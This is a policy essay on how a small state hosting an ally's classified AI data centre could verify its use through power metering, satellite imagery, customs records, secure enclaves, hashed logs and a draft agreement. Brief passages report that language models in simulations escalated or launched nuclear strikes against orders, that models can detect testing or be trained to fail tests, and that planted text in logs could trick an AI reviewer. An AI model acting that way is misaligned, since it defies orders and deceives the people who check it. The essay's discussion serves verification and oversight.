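A declared data centre might contain an undeclared room full of chips. International nuclear inspectors check the layout of the facilities they visit, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* describes. A host state's engineers could do the same at an AI site by comparing the drawings with the building's real dimensions and tracing the cables and cooling pipes. This requires no new technology. But the engineers would also learn where the secure communications rooms were, so the sending state would probably insist on managed access.

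They could also look for missing electricity. If 20 megawatts entered the building and the meters in the declared halls and cooling plant recorded only 18, the missing 2 megawatts could power nearly 1,200 chips. A dishonest operator might attribute the difference to cooling. At a site whose computers draw 20 megawatts, cooling and other equipment could plausibly use anything from 4 to 10 megawatts, and that 6-megawatt range is enough to power about 3,500 chips. The host should ask for separate meters on the computers and the cooling, preferably while the site is still under construction.

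### Finding undeclared sites

Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest challenge. Large ones are easier to find because, as Epoch AI notes, their cooling equipment is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites and other methods can detect most sites with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts, if nobody has tried to hide them. Such a site can fit into 2,000 square metres but typically needs an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3 per cent of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have a cooling tower, so an analyst who saw one in a satellite image would have good reason to examine the building more closely.

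The best test Koopmanschap and Barten cite for this threshold used a computer program to identify data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Smaller sites look like other buildings. A data centre of about one megawatt can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Some AI research needs even fewer chips. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new techniques behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Deliberate concealment makes sites harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with as many as 100,000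 H100s.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested satellite images on two known sites. In April 2025, the developer of a new data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, analysts estimated a capacity of 200 to 500 megawatts from the cooling equipment, compared with a published figure of 300. The study concluded that satellite images are good for following construction but poor for finding unknown data centres or tracking their operation.

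Infrared images show a little more about how a site is operating because working equipment gives off heat. SatVu, which sells such images, says they show whether a whole site or only some of its sections are active. Its images have a resolution of 3.5 metres by day or night, according to DataCentreNews UK. A host might use them to notice activity in a supposedly idle hall, but not to learn what the equipment was doing.

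A state might also try to hide a data centre under the sea. Teague and colleagues think that infrared cameras would probably miss it unless it was in shallow, calm water. But they consider large training runs underwater very difficult, because equipment fails constantly and somebody has to repair it by hand. One 54-day training run on 16,384 chips was interrupted unexpectedly about every three hours. A coastal host would do best to watch for construction, since perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables.

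### What a small host can do alone

Koopmanschap and Barten, considering a search of another country's territory, point out that any state can use satellites without permission, but aerial photography needs access to airspace and electricity monitoring needs help from the utilities. A host has its own airspace, utilities, customs service and planning offices, so it can do many things that a foreign inspector would have to negotiate.

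Electricity records are probably a host state's best source for finding hidden sites. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out from offices and shops, which use much less at night, but not from smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. A small country may have few enough sites with such loads for officials to visit them all. A data centre drawing 100 kilowatts would not stand out from ordinary businesses.

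A foreign base might also generate its own power, in which case the host would have to look for the generators. Aerial surveys can reveal them. A 2025 survey of Colossus found 35 gas turbines, although the company's permits covered only 15.

Commercial satellite images are affordable for watching a known site but expensive for searching a whole country. At $15 a square kilometre, near the bottom of the Federation of American Scientists' price range, one set of images covering a country the size of the Netherlands would cost about $600,000, and someone would still have to study them.

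Customs records can help trace chips. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States asked Malaysia that year to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and that Malaysia set up a task force to tighten its rules. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that had gone through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

Those 50 shipments were worth only about $13.4 million, a small part of the trade. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diverted chips are discovered, but considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. A sending state may not need to smuggle chips, because some base agreements, like the one with South Korea, exempt its military cargo from customs inspection.

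Customs records also do not show who uses the chips after they arrive. In June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Malaysia was checking a newspaper report that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data. The engineers reportedly planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. Two months later, the Dutch government was also following up a press story about computers on its own territory.

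A small host needs a partner state to obtain some evidence. It is unlikely to have spies or interception stations that could uncover a secret programme, and the chip makers' full sales records are mostly abroad. Even international nuclear inspectors rely on tips from national intelligence agencies. The partner best able to help is often the United States, which may also be the sending state. A partner that is not the sending state may still have its own reasons for making an accusation, as the United States did at Khalifa port. Several small hosts could share the cost of analysts and a secure computing cluster, which would make each less dependent on one powerful ally.

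Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, a possible model, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but a host that sheltered an ally's intelligence officer could badly damage the alliance. It could more easily protect its own citizens who wire the building or service the cooling, by legally allowing them to report what they saw to an official with a security clearance. The Dutch government learned about the Israeli data only because people inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence had talked to reporters.

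### Keeping AI sites away from other military secrets

Inspections would be easier to negotiate at a site that holds no other secrets. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. If a data centre is inside a missile base, the sending state can reasonably refuse inspections to protect the base's other secrets. It would lose most of that excuse if the same computers were in a separate compound some distance away.

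Fear of spying has limited arms control before. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the inspections discussed in the talks leading to the 1963 test-ban treaty offered both assurance and opportunities for espionage. The treaty left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

However, armed forces have practical reasons to want AI systems near other military facilities. A base already has guards, staff with security clearances and perhaps air defences, and a short cable is easier to protect than a long one. Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. A commander could reasonably conclude that important computers belong behind air defences. Commercial data centres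 on military land would also bring AI systems closer to military facilities.

The attacks do not settle the argument, because a data centre on a base gives an enemy one more reason to attack the base, while a separate site that secretly does military work could put a nearby town at risk.

Separation is most realistic for large training sites, which need a lot of land and power wherever they are and can usually be some distance from the troops. It is much less realistic for a few servers at a command post, because officers may need them when outside connections fail. Computers that have to be on a base could be in a building with its own gate, power meter and data cable, so that inspectors could reach them without crossing the rest of the site. On a base divided like those in Finland, the gate and meter could be in the shared area.

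## Showing what a classified AI system does without revealing it

Counting the chips at an ally's AI site and reading its power meter does not tell a host state what the system is for or what it can do. The ally could let the host inspect the model, its instructions and its data, but those are what the ally most wants to keep secret. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, because they need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how to build one.

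### What warhead inspectors do

Arms treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly limited missiles and bombers rather than warheads, partly because it was hard to check a warhead without exposing its design (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*). Information barriers are meant to solve this problem by showing the inspector only an agreed result.

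In one approach, which American laboratories developed, inspectors pick a deployed weapon at random, treat it as genuine, and compare each warhead due for dismantling with it. The method has to accept real warheads, reject fakes and reveal nothing else.

Both sides also have to trust the barrier. Its owner could rig it to approve everything, and an inspector could hide a recorder in it. An ordinary computer chip has millions of parts too small for X-rays to show, so some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s. Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier with no digital parts. It has about 500 components, each large enough to check individually, and only 15 of them carry the detector's raw signal. The device counts neutrons that arrive within two agreed slices of time, and a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness prevents inspectors from working out the design from the counts. In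 a trial, it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. Its designers have not yet worked out how to certify the components or the equipment around them.

An AI barrier could not be nearly so simple, because it would have to run the model it tests, which takes chips with tens of billions of transistors.

A model also gives off no physical signal of how it will behave, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where Kowitt and colleagues tested their device. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz write that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced military model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic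 escalation. They cite simulations in which older language models, playing national leaders, sometimes escalated without warning. In one study, models launched nuclear strikes against orders.

They are right about prediction, but a host can often ask an easier question about the past, such as whether an ally used a system to choose targets last month. Good records could answer that even if nobody can predict what the model will do next.

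### Tests with only the result released

Governments already test AI models in secret and release part of what they learn. In 2024 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons began testing whether Anthropic's AI model Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model. The agency kept its secrets but gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's staff could lawfully read. Anthropic used the list to build a filter. In a test on invented prompts, the filter caught 94.8 per cent of the questions about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, but with real users it wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news.

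A host testing an ally's classified model would have to protect the model as well as the questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did both. Google supplied a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and outside evaluators supplied secret test questions. The model and questions went into an enclave, a protected computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory. The enclave's chip uses a secret key from the factory to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and each side checks the fingerprint before sending anything. The enclave then runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

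Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), who announced the trial in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, suggested that the method could suit sensitive tests by government bodies. In March 2026 the US government's AI testing centre agreed to research such methods with OpenMined, the non-profit whose software ran the trial. The research covers cases where national security requires secrecy, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

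The evaluators still had to trust Google, because its own services signed and verified the certificate and they could not inspect some of its code. The model also ran on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together against them. Two companies might reasonably accept that risk, but it is greater for a host whose ally is the United States, because the cloud company and the chip maker would probably both be American. Enclaves have also had security flaws. Baker and colleagues cite a report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant Intel and AMD technology.

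Releasing only a pass or fail result for each test limits how much information can leak. A thousand such results contain at most 1,000 bits, while a model's 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, contain 1.6 trillion. But even one result can be worth protecting. If a host asked whether the model could break into a particular army's network, the answer would be useful to that army.

The result can also be wrong. Scher notes that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that current methods do not reliably correct for this. An ally could also deliberately train its model to fail. Both problems make it easier to prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Abilities are weak evidence of purpose too, since most good general-purpose models could sort intercepted calls. A host should probably use these tests to check for specific dangers, such as hacking, and rely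 on other evidence to establish what the system is for.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

The main difficulty with any such test is that the ally can pass it with one model and run another. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) address this in *Attestable Audits* by using a hash, a short string of characters computed from the whole model file that changes if anyone alters even one weight. An enclave tests the model and publishes the model's score and hash. A second enclave then makes the model available to users. It runs the model only if the hash matches the published one, and it attaches a signed certificate to every answer.

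The prototype ran a small model on ordinary processors and produced fewer than two words or word fragments a second, about a hundred times slower than the same model on a graphics chip. Its developers expect that suitable graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about five times normal use.

The system protects users, who can reject any answer that comes without a certificate, but a host would not see the answers because they go to the ally's officers. The ally could run the approved model in a certified enclave and a different one on another server. To catch that, inspectors would have to account for all the computing done at the site. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system, still at the design stage, that would do this with network taps and repeated computation, which each side would run on computers it trusts. Cankaya suggests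 that a random sample of the records could show whether the site ran only approved models with approved supporting software.

New instructions can change what a model does without changing its weights, so a host should approve the model, its instructions and its data connections together. But correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash as much as giving the system a new purpose does, so the ally would need fresh approval for every small update. To avoid this, the two governments could let the ally register routine updates itself and have the host test a few at random.

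### Proofs that do not depend on the chip maker

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they ran a computation correctly without revealing the secret data they used. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties them to one set of weights. For any result, the owner can then supply a proof that the committed model produced it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that the guarantee comes from cryptography, so nobody has to trust a chip maker. That would be a considerable advantage for a host whose ally and chips are both American.

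Anyone can check such a proof within seconds, but producing it takes far longer. Xia and colleagues cite a system that needs almost 15 minutes for one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over about 2,000 word fragments. Newer systems are much faster. The same survey lists a commercial one, Attestable, that handles 53 fragments a second for a model with 31 billion weights, which is about 20 times as fast, though on a newer chip. The owner has to commit to the weights only once and can reuse the commitment in later audits, according to *zkLLMPoT* (2026). Proving how a leading model was trained is further off. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that a usable proof of concept would take about three years.

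Faster chips will not remove one limit of these proofs, which arises when the correctness of an output depends on human judgment or on facts outside the computer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves in a standard mathematical model that no zero-knowledge method can cover all such cases. A method can cover them if the outside source signs each of its answers. For example, whether a man on a target list is a fighter is a fact outside the computer. If an officer digitally signed each approval, the ally could prove that someone had approved every target, without naming the officer or the targets, but could not prove that the officer was right.

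### Records opened after an incident

*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) points out that a state could load different software onto a weapon soon after inspectors had approved it. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a way round this. Whenever a remotely operated weapon attacks, the state that owns it keeps a full record, including what was on the operator's screen and a video of their hands on the controls. A separate "glass box", whose design is public, stores only the time and a hash of the record. Inspectors collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack. If someone later questions the attack, the state hands over the record and the inspectors compute the hash again. If anyone has changed the record, the two hashes will not match. Altmann expects the wait for the record to last months, but probably not much more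 than a year.

A host could use the same method for an AI site. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so one for each day's log would total less than 12 kilobytes a year, and the host would need no experts to store them. But a hash shows only that nobody changed the log afterwards, and the log may have been false or incomplete to begin with. The ally may also refuse to open the log, so the two governments should agree beforehand what a refusal will mean.

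### Telling a few people

A host can also ask its ally to brief a few people with security clearances. American rules allow this by exception, as they did for the Russians who attended missile tests. The policy that Aftergood quotes also requires the agency to have an information-sharing agreement with the foreign government. Each exception for Russia concerned a particular test, and for the third, in August 2011, the Americans sent no invitations and disclosed nothing. Because an exception permits a briefing but does not guarantee one, a host should ask its ally to obtain the exception before they sign an agreement, and the agreement should require the briefing.

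Officials are the easiest people to brief, but they work for ministers who may want the project to go ahead. A small parliamentary committee with opposition members would be more independent, and some of its members would probably still be there after an election. The agreement would have to name the committee as a recipient, or the ally could treat it as a third party and forbid ministers to tell it anything. Larger groups are also more likely to leak. If each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them will leak it is about 6 per cent for six people and 26 per cent for a committee of 30.

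A third party that both governments trust could examine the system and report only a conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has done something similar for a commercial model. When Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the institute was the only body outside the United States that could assess its safety, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. It adds that governments do not want to rely on companies' claims or on classified American assessments. However, a host state in dispute with Washington might not regard a British institute as neutral.

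Small host states could also pool their experts. UK AISI describes a joint test of AI agents in which it led one part and Singapore's institute led the other. Earlier joint tests had shown that small differences in method could greatly change the results, so an agreement should set the method before anyone sees a score.

### The cloud company as a witness

A company that runs the computers knows things about its customer that the host state does not. Microsoft confirmed from its own business records, without opening the files, that the Israeli military was using storage in the Netherlands. Baker and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could be required to report violations, since they may notice them sooner than an international inspector. A company's failure to report a violation could be a sign that it was complicit.

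The duty would work best for facts that a company already records, such as who pays the bill, how much capacity the customer uses, and whether the customer has suddenly moved a lot of data out. It should also require the company to preserve evidence after a credible accusation, because a customer can empty its storage in days.

A company with a classified contract may be legally forbidden to tell the host anything. The sending state would need to waive that secrecy in the agreement, at least for the facts on the list. Even then, the duty would not help at a site where the armed forces own and run the servers themselves.

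### A draft agreement

The clauses below are invented examples of what a host state could ask for when it offers land and power for a classified AI site.

1. Stated purpose. Before the site opens, the sending state shall give the host a written description of what the system is for, what kinds of data it takes in, and who receives its output.
2. Changed use. The sending state shall tell the host at least 30 days before any change that would make this description untrue. In an emergency it may tell the host up to 48 hours afterwards.
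3. Excluded uses. Unless the host has agreed in writing, the sending state shall not use the site to choose targets for attack or to process the communications of people in the host state. Silence is not agreement.
4. Named recipients. The host shall name six people with security clearances, including two engineers and two members of parliament from different parties. The sending state shall obtain any permission it needs to brief them and their successors.
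5. Visits. Any two of the named recipients may visit the site up to six times a year, at 12 hours' notice. The sending state may cover equipment, but must then show by other means that the equipment has no connection with an excluded use.
6. Logs. The sending state shall keep a log of every job for five years, including the model and instructions used. It shall give the host a hash of the log each day and, within 14 days of a request, open any entries that the named recipients choose. The host may meter the site's electricity and the volume of data on its cables.
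7. Suspension. If the sending state breaks clause 3 or refuses to open an entry, the host may disconnect the site's outside data lines until the two governments have settled the matter.

Suppose the small coastal state with the weather servers had signed these terms, and its ally secretly began using the servers to choose targets. The duty to report a changed use would achieve nothing by itself, since it relies on the ally to admit the change. Visits would not help much either, because the ally could pause the work for a few hours after getting notice.

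The first sign of targeting would be on the electricity meter. The forecasts need the chips for two hours a day and the targeting needs them for three, so the meter would show five hours of heavy use instead of two. If the ally said the extra use came from more detailed forecasts, the weather institute could ask to see them.

If the ally recorded the targeting jobs honestly in the log and all jobs were about the same length, three in five entries would concern targets. A random sample of three would have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the ally left those jobs out, the log would account for only two of the five hours. The ally could fill the other three with invented forecasts, but the host's engineers could rerun a few and see whether the results matched.

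A determined ally could still get round this by running real forecasts at home and logging them as work done in the hall. The host's best remaining evidence would be the volume of data on the cable, since drone video contains far more data than buoy readings, but a targeting system that handled only text might still escape notice. If only one job in a thousand involved targeting, the host would also need a much larger sample, about 3,000 entries, for a 95 per cent chance of finding such a job.

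Opening thousands of log entries would expose many legitimate secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system could read the sensitive material and release only a harmless conclusion, and they estimate that such a system would take one to four years to develop. It would need to be hard to trick, because the ally writes the log and could plant text telling the system to approve everything.

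The draft would therefore catch a careless ally and probably a moderately careful one. An ally determined to cheat would have to forge records every day, whereas without the agreement it would only have to send a file. It would also need staff who knew about the forgery, any of whom might talk.

### What land and power can buy

A host has little chance of getting such terms unless the sending state needs something from it. The argument that it can get them is that the sending state wants land and electricity the host controls, would lose time or money by going elsewhere, and will accept checks if they are less of a burden than that. The host wants to know what the checks reveal, and can understand it and keep it secret. On this argument, the host can ask for verification in return for the land and electricity.

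The argument assumes that the sending state cannot easily go elsewhere. This assumption is fairly safe for a large training centre but much less so for a finished model, which the state could move to almost any country with a reliable power supply. Even with a training centre, the host should settle the terms before it approves the grid connection. Several hosts could also agree to ask for the same terms, so that the sending state would gain less by moving between them.

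The sending state also has to find the checks worth accepting, and it may fear that the host will leak what it learns. Suppose that building in the host state provides electricity two years earlier, which is worth $3 billion to the sending state, and that the checks cost $200 million to run. If the sending state sees a 5 per cent chance of a leak that would do $20 billion of damage, the total expected cost is $1.2 billion and the deal is still worth making. If it puts the chance at 15 per cent, the total rises to $3.2 billion and it will build somewhere else. The host can make a deal more likely by briefing fewer people and accepting yes-or-no results where they are enough.

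Pessimists have some support from history, since Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new arms agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. But those agreements limited what states could do with their own forces, which is much more to ask than access to one building on another country's land. States also bargain over how much checking to accept. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. A host state that is refused six visits a year may likewise still be able to negotiate two.

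The host may also have nobody who can understand what it is entitled to see. This problem is serious but temporary, because a large site takes years to build and the host could train engineers in the meantime. It could ask the sending state to pay for their training, though they should also learn from someone other than that state. Until the engineers are ready, the host can collect the daily hashes, which will be just as useful later.

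The assumption that the host wants to know is the hardest to defend. Its ministers may want the investment and the alliance, and a briefing could oblige them to object. Prime Minister Hansen had a good chance to ask about the weapons going to Greenland and did not ask. Better technology will not help when a government prefers not to know. Courts may help, since they can hold a state responsible for what it ought to have known, but they usually rule years later.

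Parliament could pass a law before any particular site is under discussion. The law could forbid the grid operator to connect a foreign government's AI site until a minister has stated publicly that the named recipients have been briefed and have opened a sample of the logs from a trial run. A minister who preferred not to know would have to delay the project or make a false statement that six people could contradict.
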